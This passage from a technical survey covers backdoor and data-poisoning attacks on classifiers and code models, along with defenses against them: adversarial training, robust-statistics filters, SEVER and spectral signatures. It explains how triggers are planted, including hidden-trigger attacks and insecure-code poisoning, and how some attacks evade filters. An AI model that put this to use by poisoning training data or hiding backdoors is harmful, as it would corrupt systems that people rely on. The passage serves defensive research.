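½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x)),

where x is a training example, y is its label (+1 or −1), and the sum runs over the training set. The first term keeps the weights small, and the second penalizes every example that does not score at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose the poisoned example has label +1, a value of r for one unused feature, and zero for everything else. The weight a on that feature affects only the poisoned example's penalty, so the learner in effect minimizes ½a² + C · max(0, 1 − ar) on its own. If r is greater than 1/√C, the best choice is a = 1/r, and the poisoned example gets its full score of 1.

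This calculation does not depend on the number of clean examples. The other weights are the same as they would be without the poison, so the clean and poisoned classifiers agree on every ordinary input, and no test on ordinary data can distinguish them. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds enough of the unused feature to outweigh the rest of the input. Manoj and Blum's theorem requires more examples because it covers every ERM learner, including one that fits the poisoned messages using the other words in them, while a learner that prefers small weights is more predictable.

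If the clean data uses every direction, or the attacker doesn't know of an unused one, Peinemann and colleagues use a random direction for the trigger. The poisoned example must then outweigh the combined effect of all the clean ones. Its length must be about nτR, where n is the number of examples, R is the length of the longest clean example, and τ bounds the cosine of the angle between the trigger's direction and any clean example. With 10,000 examples and τ = 0.05, the poisoned example would be about 500 times as long as the longest clean one, and even a crude outlier check would find it.

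In experiments by Peinemann and colleagues, much shorter poisoned examples worked. They tested seven data sets, including one of spam with about 2,000 training messages. On the classification tasks, one poisoned example made the model give every triggered input the attacker's label. For the spam data and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. They did not test whether a filter would catch it. Their proof for neural networks also requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values, so it has little bearing on networks whose weights change a lot in training.

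All of these attacks mislabel the poisoned examples, which a human reviewer might notice. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) bounds both kinds of error for neural networks of a fixed size. If 10% of the target class carries the trigger, the error on ordinary inputs is at most about 4.2 times the error on the poisoned training set, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. The attack therefore stays hidden when the network fits a large training set well.

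Triggered inputs are harder to cover because the trigger appears only on target-class examples in the training set. Yu and colleagues require three conditions on the trigger. It must keep a cleanly trained network from recognizing the target class, since otherwise a network trained on the poisoned data could fit the poisoned examples without learning the trigger. It must also look much the same on every input, and the network must respond to the trigger alone almost as it does to an input that contains it.

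### What the defender can do with the same theory

The attack on linear filters puts a large weight on a feature that ordinary mail doesn't use, so a defender can try limiting the weights. Suppose the clean data have margin γ, the defender knows γ, and the trigger moves a message by a distance of at most γ. The defender looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that scores every training example at least 1 on the side given by its label. Such a vector exists for clean data. If it also fits a large enough set of poisoned examples, some genuine spam message must score at least 1 on the spam side while its triggered version scores at least 1 on the other. The trigger then changes the score by at least 2 over a distance of at most γ, which requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the limit. So no such fit exists when the data contain enough poison, and the defender learns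 that something is wrong, but not which examples are responsible.

Manoj and Blum extend this idea to other classes with adversarial training, which trains a model to label each input correctly even after the worst permitted change. They define a function's robust loss as the share of examples it misclassifies under at least one permitted patch, counting no change as a patch. The defender finds the function with the lowest robust loss on the training set, accepts it if that loss is small, and otherwise rejects the data as poisoned.

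With a lot of poison, the robust loss can't be small, because a function must call triggered spam "not spam" to fit the poisoned examples but call the same messages "spam" to be robust on genuine spam. With little poison, the defender can safely accept. The true function resists every patch on the clean examples and is wrong only on the poison, so its robust loss is η, the poisoned share of the training data. The chosen function's robust loss is therefore at most η. As with ordinary ERM, its mistakes can affect at most a share η/(1 − η) of the clean examples. With enough clean data, a trigger works on at most about that share of ordinary mail, which is about 1% when η is 1%.

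How much data is enough depends here on the VC dimension of the robust losses, which can be infinite even when d is finite. For linear filters with convex, symmetric sets of permitted changes, this dimension is at most d + 1. Finding the function with the lowest robust loss can also be computationally infeasible.

Manoj and Blum tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a small neural network to which their theorem does not strictly apply. The trigger was a faint "X" in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted every triggered digit read as 0. For adversarial training, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 30% of its range and used a search to approximate the worst change.

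| η | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Robust loss on training data, adversarial training | Error on clean test images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

With ordinary training, the error on clean test images stayed at 1% to 2%, so an accuracy check would have missed the backdoor. With adversarial training, the robust loss rose steadily with η. At 5% poison, it was only four points above the clean level. A defender with no clean data for comparison might overlook that increase, but adversarial training had removed the backdoor at that poison level. Results were similar for the other nine target digits.

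### The assumption that the defender knows the possible triggers

All these defenses assume that the defender knows the set of permitted patches, though not which one the attacker chose. In the MNIST trial, the "X" was faint enough to lie within the changes that the network was trained to resist. A real defender has to guess the set of permitted patches. The trigger falls outside the set if the guess is too narrow, while a guess that is too wide includes changes that alter the true label, and no function can resist every change in such a set.

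Gao, Wu and colleagues showed how much the guess matters in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). They planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 triggered by a 3 × 3-pixel checkerboard. Training against small changes to every pixel left the attack 100% successful, even when accuracy had fallen to about 80%. Up to a point, allowing larger changes made the backdoor stronger. The checkerboard changes a few pixels by a lot, so it lies outside the set of small changes. Training against slight shifts in pixel positions, which distort the checkerboard, reduced the attack's success to 3% at an accuracy of 84%.

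The results were reversed when the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image. Training against small pixel changes reduced the attack's success from 98% to under 5%, while training against shifts did not work well. Combining the two reduced the average success over seven attacks from 97% to 2.4%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) sums up several experimental studies as finding that models made robust to some adversarial attacks can become more vulnerable to backdoors.

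### Filtering and robust learning are nearly the same problem

Adversarial training on the full data set leaves a robust loss of up to about η, which is too much when η is 20%. To do better, a defender could delete the poison first. Manoj and Blum proved that, under their assumptions, even a cleverer learner can't gain much by skipping this step, because any robust learner also yields a filter for the poison.

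One direction is straightforward. Suppose η is at most 1/3, a filter deletes at most a fraction ε ≤ 1/10 of the clean examples, and some function has a robust loss of about ε on the remaining set. Clean examples make up well over half of that set, so the function's robust loss on them is less than about 2ε. With enough data, adversarial training on the remaining set then gives a function that resists every permitted trigger on nearly all ordinary inputs.

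For the other direction, η must be at most 1/6, and the defender needs a learner that produces a robust function even when a fraction 2η of its data is poisoned. The defender splits the training set at random into two halves, trains a robust function on each, and deletes from each half the examples that the function trained on the other half misclassifies. The learner must tolerate a poisoned fraction above η because one half may by chance get more than its share of the poisoned examples. A poisoned example is spam that contains the trigger and is labeled "not spam". A robust function classifies it as spam, so the defender deletes it.

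For example, a defender might have 100,000 messages, 10,000 of them poisoned, and a learner with a robust loss of 1%. If half of ordinary mail is spam, each function is wrong on at most 2% of triggered spam, so at most about 200 poisoned messages survive the filter. The filter also removes up to about 900 clean messages. The true function's robust loss on the remaining data is then about 0.2%, and adversarial training can handle the rest. Manoj and Blum attribute the gap between 1/3 and 1/6 to their method of proof.

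The result supports defenses that look for poison directly, such as spectral filters, which search for outliers in a network's internal representations. It compares how much data the two problems need, and the comparison extends to running time only when the defender can minimize the robust loss efficiently, as is possible for linear filters whose permitted changes form a bounded, convex, symmetric set. Manoj and Blum left open which problems allow both efficient adversarial training and an efficient filter.

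## Filtering outliers with robust statistics

A filter must tell harmful examples from clean ones. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly on the simpler task of estimating the mean of a set of points when an attacker has replaced a fraction η of them. Their methods apply to learning because most training algorithms also average over examples.

### Why simple methods fail in high dimensions

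Suppose each clean point is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One replaced point can move the average as far as the attacker likes, but it hardly affects the median. If the attacker replaces a random 5% of the points with huge values, the points above the median are the attacker's 5% and another 45% that are clean. That 45% is 47.4% of the remaining clean points, so the median moves to 0.066, the value that 47.4% of clean points exceed. An attacker who replaces the lowest points instead of random ones can move it to 0.126.

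Now let each point have p = 10,000 independent coordinates, each with this distribution. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true means. The attacker again controls 5% of the points and sets every coordinate of each to 1. That value is not unusual, since about 16% of clean points exceed it in any given coordinate.

Pruning, which means deleting every point far from the center, fails to remove the poisoned points. A clean point's squared distance from the mean is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so clean points lie about √p = 100 from the mean, nearly all of them between 97 and 103. The poisoned points lie at exactly 100, so no distance cutoff can separate them from the clean ones. They shift the average by 0.05 in every coordinate, for a total error of η√p = 5. This is a large error, since a normal distribution centered 5 away from the true mean overlaps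 the true distribution by only about 1%. Taking the median of each coordinate separately does worse, because each of the 10,000 medians shifts by 0.066, for a total error of 6.6.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, can also have an error of order η√p. The Tukey median, which in effect takes medians along every possible direction, has an error of order η in any number of dimensions. No estimator can improve on that order, because the attacker can make two normal distributions with means about η apart look the same. However, the Tukey median is NP-hard to compute in general, and the method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe for reaching the same error takes time exponential in p. Until 2016, nobody had an efficient method whose error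 didn't grow with the dimension.

### Poison that moves the mean inflates the variance

The defender doesn't need to find every poisoned point. If the attacker placed each one at distance 100 in its own random direction, it might be impossible to tell them from clean points, but their effects on the mean would largely cancel out. Among a million points, 50,000 such outliers would move the mean by only about 0.02. To do much damage, many poisoned points must shift the mean in roughly the same direction.

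Say they move the mean by Δ in some direction. They make up only a fraction η of the data, so on average they must lie at least Δ/η from the true mean in that direction. Their squared distances then average at least (Δ/η)², which adds at least η(Δ/η)² = Δ²/η to the variance. In the example, Δ is 5 and the poison adds 500 in a direction where clean data has a variance of 1. (The defender has to measure from the poisoned mean and finds a total variance of 476.)

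The converse is more useful to a defender: if no direction has an unusually large variance, the average is close to the true mean, whatever poison is still in the data. To prove this, let g be the distance between the average of the poisoned points and the average of the remaining clean ones. Along the line joining these two averages, the variance of the whole set is

(1 − η) · (clean variance) + η · (poison variance) + η(1 − η)g².

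The poison variance can't be negative. The attacker can lower the clean variance below 1 by choosing which clean points to remove, but removing the most extreme 5% of a normal distribution only lowers it to 0.76. If the defender finds that the variance is at most 1.1 in every direction, then g² is at most (1.1 − 0.95 × 0.76)/(0.05 × 0.95). So g is at most about 2.8, and the poison shifts the mean by at most ηg = 0.14. Removing clean points can shift the mean by another 0.11, which is the effect of removing the top 5% of a normal distribution. The total error is at most 0.25, compared with 5 for pruning. This calculation ignores sampling error but holds in any number of dimensions.

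The normal distribution matters here only because deleting a few points from a sample can't change its mean or variance much. Diakonikolas and Kane call a clean sample stable if deleting any η fraction of its points shifts the mean by at most s and keeps the variance in every direction within s²/η of 1. If the clean sample is stable and the poisoned set's largest variance in any direction is 1 + λ, the error of the poisoned set's mean is at most of order s + √(ηλ).

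### The filter

When some direction does have too much variance, the defender knows where to look for poison. The filter repeats these steps:

1. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix of the points still in the set.
2. Find the direction v in which the points vary most, which is the top eigenvector of that matrix.
3. If the variance along v is about what clean data would have, stop and return m.
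4. Otherwise, give each point x the score (v · (x − m))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Delete points with high scores and go back to step 1.

The filter will delete some clean points, so step 5 has to set the cutoff where the filter deletes more poison than clean data. If the clean data are normally distributed, the defender knows how many clean points to expect beyond any distance. If the variance is too large, there must be some distance beyond which there are several times as many points as expected. The filter deletes every point beyond that distance, and at least two thirds of them are poison.

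If the defender knows only an upper bound on the variance of the clean data, the filter uses a random cutoff. It considers only the fraction η of points with the highest scores and deletes each with probability proportional to its score. Poisoned points account for at least half of the total score in this group, so on average the filter deletes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones.

With probability at least 2/3, the filter keeps at least a share 1 − 6η of the clean points throughout. The proof uses the number of missing clean points plus the number of remaining poisoned points. This sum starts at no more than 2ηn, because the attacker replaced up to ηn clean points with poisoned ones. It never rises on average and can't be negative, so the probability that it ever exceeds 6ηn is at most 1/3. Each round always removes the point with the highest score, so the filter stops after at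 most n rounds.

In the example, each poisoned point has a score of 95² = 9,025, while clean points average 26. The poisoned points are the top 5% of scores, and since their scores are equal, the filter deletes them all in one round. An attacker who spreads the poison over several directions can make the filter take more rounds.

### How accurate the estimate is

The remaining error depends on how heavy the tails of the clean data may be. This table omits constant factors, sets η = 0.05 and p = 10,000, and scales the data so that the clean variance is 1 (at most 1 in the fourth row).

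| Method | Assumption about the clean data | Order of error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning or coordinate medians | Normal, known covariance | η√p | 5 |
| Filter | Normal, known covariance | η√log(1/η) | 0.09 |
| Filter | Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | η^(3/4) | 0.11 |
| Filter | Bounded covariance | √η | 0.22 |
| Search over all directions | Normal, known covariance | η | 0.05 |

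For data with bounded covariance, no method can improve on an error of order √η in the mean. Suppose a fraction η of the clean points lies at distance 1/√η in one direction. These points add only about η · (1/√η)² = 1 to the variance, but they shift the mean by η/√η = √η. An attacker can delete them or insert them into data that had none, so the defender can't tell whether the clean distribution includes them. For normal data, the filter's error exceeds the statistical limit by a factor of √log(1/η). Statistical query lower bounds suggest that no polynomial-time method can close this gap when the attacker can both add and remove points.

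These guarantees also need a lot of data. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) proved in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that the filter needs about p/η² points for normal data and p/η for data with bounded covariance, up to logarithmic factors. Both are close to the minimum possible, and in the example they come to about 4 million and 200,000 points respectively.

They also tested the filter on simulated data with η = 10% and 100 to 400 dimensions. Its error was almost the same as that of averaging the clean points alone, while the errors of pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. They had to adjust the cutoffs to get this result, because a direct implementation of the original algorithm often deleted no outliers. They also added fake points to the genetic data of about 1,400 Europeans. The filter removed most of the fakes, but it also removed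 some real people from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data. A defender whose training set includes small groups should expect the same, since a rare group can look like a small cluster of poison.

Most proofs about filters also assume that η is small. At η = 1/2 the task is impossible, because the attacker can supply a second data set as large and as plausible as the first. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method with an error of order √(η/(1 − 2η)) for bounded covariance, which is the best possible for every η below 1/2. The best filter the paper cites has an error of order √η/(1 − 2η). At η = 45%, these expressions are 2.1 and 6.7. For small η they are nearly equal, and a filter takes much less computation.

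### Removing outliers before training

The simplest way to use a filter is to delete outliers from the training set and then train as usual. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much damage any attack can do to this defense on a given data set. Their attacker can only add points, and they give the number added as a percentage of the clean data, so their "30% poison" means η = 23%.

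Let a be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The trained model minimizes its total loss on everything that passes the filter, so its total loss is no higher than that of any other model θ. Losses are never negative, which means that its loss on the clean points alone is no higher either. Hence, for every θ, the trained model's average loss on clean data is at most

(average loss of θ on clean data) + a · (largest loss of θ on any point that could pass the filter).

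Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that makes this bound smallest. At each step, they find the permitted point on which the current θ does worst, then adjust θ to do better on it. These points also form an attack, and its damage nearly matches the bound if the attacker can't influence the filter. The method requires a convex loss. It also assumes that the training loss on clean data is close to the test loss, and that the clean points the filter deletes don't matter much.

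"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tests a filter that deletes points too far from the center of their class, either in overall distance or along the line between the two class centers. The filter was given the true centers in both of the following tests. It protected a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. With 30% poison, the certified limit on the error was 7%, and no attack tried raised the error above 4%. But for a classifier of IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, which gave the attacker many ways to create harmful points that the filter would keep.

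A real defender has to estimate the centers from poisoned data. When the defense did this, 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, because the poisoned points shifted a center and tilted the permitted region toward themselves. At 5% poison or less, the defense still protected the digit classifier. Computing the bound also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defenses at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

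In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) later defeated several outlier filters that had no such guarantees. The attacks worked because the filters relied on each poisoned point looking unusual by itself, and an attacker can coordinate the points so that each looks normal.

### Filtering gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) looks for coordinated poison by its effect on training. An example's gradient lists how fast the loss on that example changes as each weight changes. Training typically stops where the average gradient is zero. Suppose the clean gradients average to a vector of length G at that point, so training on the clean data alone would still move the weights. To cancel this, the poisoned gradients must average about G/η in the opposite direction. By the same argument as for the mean, this adds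 a variance of about G²/η in that direction.

Their algorithm, SEVER, trains a model, computes every example's gradient at the trained weights, and applies one round of the filter to these gradients. It then retrains on the remaining examples and repeats until the filter deletes nothing. At that point the remaining gradients don't have too much variance in any direction, so G must be small. If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for all weights the model might use, then with probability at least 9/10 the average gradient over the clean distribution has length at most on the order of σ√η. As with the mean, this bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

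If the loss is convex, a small gradient implies that the model's loss on clean data is within order rσ√η of the best possible, where r is the radius of the region of allowed weights. For linear classifiers, the general bound on the excess loss is only of order η^(1/4), which is 0.32 at η = 1%, on a scale where a classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of 1. A small gradient implies much less for a neural network, which can have one and still make many errors. Other filters apply the same kind of score to a network's internal activations.

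SEVER did better in practice than these bounds suggest. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear spam filter on 4,137 Enron emails and attacked it with the methods of Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, the worst attack on SEVER raised the error from 3% to 7.3%, while the worst attacks on the other defenses raised it to between 13.4% and 20.5%. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment. It requires at least on the order of p/η examples, which is about 500,000 emails for 5,116 features and 1% poison. The experiment also used a simpler version of SEVER that deletes a fixed share of the data in a fixed number of rounds.

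With 3% poison, the error after two rounds was as high as 13.5%. Some poisoned emails had escaped the filter because the model classified them correctly, so their gradients were zero. Once the filter had deleted the other poison, the retrained model misclassified these emails and their scores rose. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six most damaging attacks.

### Filtering with polynomials

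The bounds for SEVER limit the loss, a stand-in for the share of inputs a classifier gets wrong. Klivans and colleagues proved in 2025 that filtering can bring the error down to 2η + ε under bounded contamination, the best that deterministic hypotheses can guarantee in general. Their theorem applies to any class whose functions are close to low-degree polynomials on clean data. With labels written as +1 or −1, this means that every function f in the class has a low-degree polynomial q for which (f(x) − q(x))² is very small on average.

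When the attacker can only flip labels, an older method works. It finds the low-degree polynomial q with the smallest average |y − q(x)| over the training set and classifies inputs by whether q(x) is above a cutoff. Flipping a label changes |y − q(x)| by at most 2, so a few flipped labels barely change the average for the right polynomial. A poisoned input can change it much more, because a polynomial may take a very large value on an input far from the clean data.

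The defender therefore has to remove inputs on which the right polynomial, q, is very large, without knowing q. Because f is always +1 or −1, q² must average close to 1 on clean data, so q² − 1 must average close to zero. The filter checks every low-degree polynomial that averages close to zero on a trusted sample of unlabeled clean inputs. If one of them has too large an average on the training set, the filter deletes the points where it is most extreme, choosing the cutoff so that at most about half of the deleted points are clean. It repeats this until no polynomial fails the check.

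After filtering, each remaining poisoned example does about as much damage as a flipped label. Suppose the attacker replaced 10 of every 100 examples and the filter deletes 6 of those 10, along with at most about 6 clean examples. The 4 remaining poisoned examples can cause about 4 errors on the filtered set. In the worst case, the learned function is also wrong on the 6 clean examples the filter deleted and the 10 the attacker removed. That makes 20 errors per 100 examples, or 2η. The total would be the same however many of the 10 poisoned examples the filter deleted.

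The theorem assumes that the defender knows the distribution of clean inputs, or can sample from it, and that polynomials rarely take values far above their average size on inputs from that distribution. Normal distributions meet the second condition, as do independent yes/no features that are equally likely to be yes or no. The running time is a bigger obstacle than these assumptions. For filters that flag a message only if each of k linear scores is above its cutoff, the learning time is p raised to a power that grows as log(k)/ε⁸, up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in p for fixed k and ε, but at ε = 0.1 the factor 1/ε⁸ is 100 million, so nobody could run the algorithm with that guarantee.

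The same filter also works under heavy contamination, where poisoned examples may outnumber clean ones. The class must then satisfy a stricter condition. Each function needs two low-degree polynomials, one never below it and one never above it, that are close to each other on average. Suppose the attacker adds three poisoned examples for every clean one, and the best function in the class is wrong on 5% of the whole set. Klivans and colleagues prove that the learner's error on clean data is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, plus ε, and that in general no learner can guarantee less than half of that. If all the poison fits a function that is wrong on every clean example, the best function may be wrong on 25% of the set, and the bound rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

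In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) removed the extreme dependence on ε for a single linear filter with yes/no features. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in p and 1/ε and tolerates bounded contamination, but its error is a small power of η instead of 2η. When the attacker corrupts only labels, they give the power as 1/25, though they think it could be improved. With one corrupted label in a million, η^(1/25) is 0.58, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

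## Spectral signatures in a network's internal representations

A backdoor trigger can be as small as one changed pixel, so a filter that examines the images themselves may miss a poisoned one. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead filtered the training data using the network's internal representations. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the input's representation at that layer. To fit the poisoned labels, the network must learn to detect the trigger, so the trigger should affect the later representations much more than it affects the image.

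Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the representations of all training examples with that label from one of the last layers, and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on v.
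5. In each class, delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The method treats each class separately because poisoned examples normally share the attacker's target label. If the attacker adds pictures of planes with a trigger and labels them "bird", the "bird" class contains a large group of birds and a small group of planes. In this section, η is the poisoned share of the target class. With ten equal classes, η is about ten times the poisoned share of the whole training set.

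### When the top direction reveals the poison

Let μ be the mean of all representations in the class, clean and poisoned together. Tran and colleagues call the two groups spectrally separable if there is a cutoff t such that

For a clean x, the probability that |(x − μ) · v| > t is less than η, and for a poisoned x, the probability that |(x − μ) · v| < t is less than η.

With η = 5%, deleting everything beyond t removes more than 95% of the poisoned examples and less than 5% of the clean ones. The defender doesn't know t, so the method deletes a fixed number of examples instead. In the worst case the definition allows, nearly as many clean examples as poisoned ones lie beyond t, and step 5 could miss about half of the poisoned examples.

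By their lemma, the two groups are spectrally separable if each has variance at most σ² in every direction and the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/η.

As in the analysis of the general filter, a gap of length Δ between the means adds η(1 − η)Δ² to the variance along the line joining them. The top direction v must have at least that much variance, and the spread within the groups accounts for at most σ² of it, so most of the gap lies along v. For η = 5%, the means are at least 2.2σ/√η apart in that direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share η of either group lies more than σ/√η from its own mean, so a cutoff between the two groups separates all but at most that share of each.

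The gap must be larger when the poison is rarer. The lemma requires a gap of 7.7σ when η is 10%, 24σ when it is 1%, and 77σ when it is 0.1%.

### A two-cluster example

Suppose a spam filter's network represents each message by two numbers, and 5,000 training messages are labeled "not spam". Among the clean messages, both numbers are normally distributed, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 1. The poisoned messages have the same variances, but the trigger raises the second number by 10 on average.

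If 250 messages are poisoned, η is 5% and the variance of the second number rises to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.75. This is more than 4, so v points along the second number. Along v, clean messages lie around 0.5 from the overall mean and poisoned ones around 9.5. The defender deletes the 375 messages with the highest scores, which include practically all the poisoned ones.

If only 150 messages are poisoned, η is 3%, and the variance of the second number is 3.91. Now v points along the first number, where clean and poisoned messages look the same. The defender deletes 225 messages, of which about 7 are poisoned, no better than a random choice. The two groups are as far apart as before, and anyone who plotted the second number would see them at once. The method goes from nearly perfect to useless when η falls below about 3.1%. (The lemma is more cautious. Since σ² is 4 here, its condition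 holds only when η is at least 24%.)

Poison that doesn't raise the variance shifts an estimate of the mean only slightly, but the 143 poisoned messages left in the data may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### From the lemma to real networks

The lemma applies to two given clouds of points, but no theorem shows that a network trained on poisoned data will produce such clouds. Tran and colleagues offer the intuition that training amplifies any signal that helps predict the label, and they check it by experiment. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which uses spectral scores as one part of a larger defense, still relies on this intuition.

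Tran and colleagues' measurements suggest that the lemma doesn't fully explain their success either. In one test, they added images of planes labeled "bird" to the real bird images. Their statistics imply that the two group means were about 68 apart, and that the real birds had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction. With η at 9%, as in that test, the lemma requires a gap of about 137. The scores of clean and poisoned images were still clearly separate, presumably because the real birds varied less along the line between the two means than in their most variable direction.

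The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues put a small colored mark on images from one class, labeled them as another class, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. Before filtering, the backdoor worked on 74% to nearly 100% of marked test images. The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of 36 runs, and in the worst run it missed 57 out of 250. After retraining, the network gave marked images the attacker's label at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a cleanly trained network did. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

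This protection discards a lot of clean data. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method deletes examples from all ten classes. With 250 poisoned images, it deletes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean.

Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to make the clean images more varied. The filter still removed all the poisoned cars labeled "pets". It failed when applied to raw pixels. Robust training methods like SEVER could not reliably find the poison either, perhaps because the network had fitted the poisoned images, so their gradients were small.

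### SPECTRE

The weakness in the two-cluster example also appears in practice. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 with 125 images, and the resulting backdoor worked on 63% of triggered images. The original method then deleted clean images, and after retraining the backdoor worked on 83%. The poisoned images differed from the clean ones in a direction where the representations varied little, so the top direction did not reveal the difference.

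SPECTRE rescales the representations so that clean data has the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. In the two-cluster example, this halves the first number. At η = 3%, the variances are then 1 and 3.91, and the poison stands out again. But the defender has to estimate the clean variances from poisoned data. If the defender used the ordinary variance of all the messages, whitening would scale both numbers to variance 1 and leave no top direction to find. Hayase and colleagues therefore use an estimator from robust statistics that a small share of poison can't distort much.

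In one test with 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 249. It found 203 with the ordinary covariance instead of the robust one, and 131 without whitening. SPECTRE also combines several directions into one score, which helps when the attacker uses different marks and the poisoned images form several small groups.

The theorem about the estimator doesn't cover these experiments. It assumes that clean data is normally distributed and requires on the order of k²/η² examples for k dimensions. The representations have 4,096 dimensions, and each class has 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues first reduce the data to the k directions with the most variance, but even k = 20 and η = 5% would require on the order of 160,000 examples. They choose k by a rule of thumb that worked well in their tests. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves, in a simplified setting,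 that a training scheme using SPECTRE as a filter keeps the model from learning a backdoor.

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE and the original method against 15 attacks that mislabeled the poisoned images. In 11 of them, the backdoor still worked on more than 80% of triggered images after the original method. After SPECTRE, it worked on at most 0.4% in all 15. In nine tests with correctly labeled poison, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image. In five of those tests, the original method found at most one poisoned image.

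### Poison without a signature

An attacker who knows about the defense can try to avoid leaving a separate cluster. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested the original method on ten pairs of image classes in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020). For each pair, they added 100 correctly labeled poisoned images to 800 clean ones and told the defender which class to search. The method flagged 135 of the 900 images. It caught no poisoned images for eight of the pairs, and 55 and 8 for the other two. A random choice of 135 would have included about 15, so for most pairs the poisoned images were less unusual than the clean ones along the top direction.

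The poison still reduced accuracy on triggered images from 99% to 44% on average. In the main setup, the victim trained only the last layer of a network already trained on other images. The earlier layers therefore couldn't learn to amplify the trigger, which may partly explain the detection result. But training the whole network doesn't guarantee a signature. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports an attack on CIFAR-10 for which the method flagged none of the poisoned images and 15% of the clean ones.

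Recent tests on models that read or write computer code have also given mixed results. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, planted backdoors in a model that summarizes Python functions and compared 28 versions of the defense on nine attacks. The version that most researchers use, which scores examples along ten directions, was not the best against six of the nine. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the training data, the backdoor worked every time after the usual version was applied and 4% of the time after the best one. In another that poisoned 10%, the backdoor still worked 99% of the time after even the best version.

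The best number of directions depended on the poisoned fraction η. At 1%, versions of the defense with ten or more directions reduced the attack's average success to 11%, while versions with one to three left it at 98%. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better. Le and colleagues could pick the best version because they knew the attack, but a real defender would have to estimate η first.

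They also found that the share of poison removed did not reliably predict whether the backdoor survived. In a small test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, less than 0.1% of the data was still poisoned after filtering, but one of the three backdoors worked every time.

Some poison has no trigger to amplify. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code in a training set with insecure code that did the same job, and left the task descriptions unchanged. Even with 20% poison, spectral signatures found at most a quarter of it, and only half of what they flagged was poisoned. A simple scanner that searches for known insecure patterns found 62% of the poison, and 80% of what it flagged was poisoned. The scanner had an advantage over the spectral method because its rules describe what insecure code looks like.

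### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no defender can detect backdoors without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The labels remained correct, and the pictures were at least somewhat realistic. A network trained on them was more likely to classify pictures of other things as cats if they contained hats. But an honest data set in which cats happened to wear hats could contain the same images and produce the same network, so a filter that has only the data can't distinguish the two cases.

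Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on unaltered ImageNet data classify it as "tennis ball". Adding antlers can likewise make a network trained on CIFAR-10 answer "deer".

Robust statistics avoids this problem by assuming something about the clean data, such as a limit on its variance, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of the argument, showing that no detector works against every attacker without some knowledge of the attack, unless the data can take only very few values.

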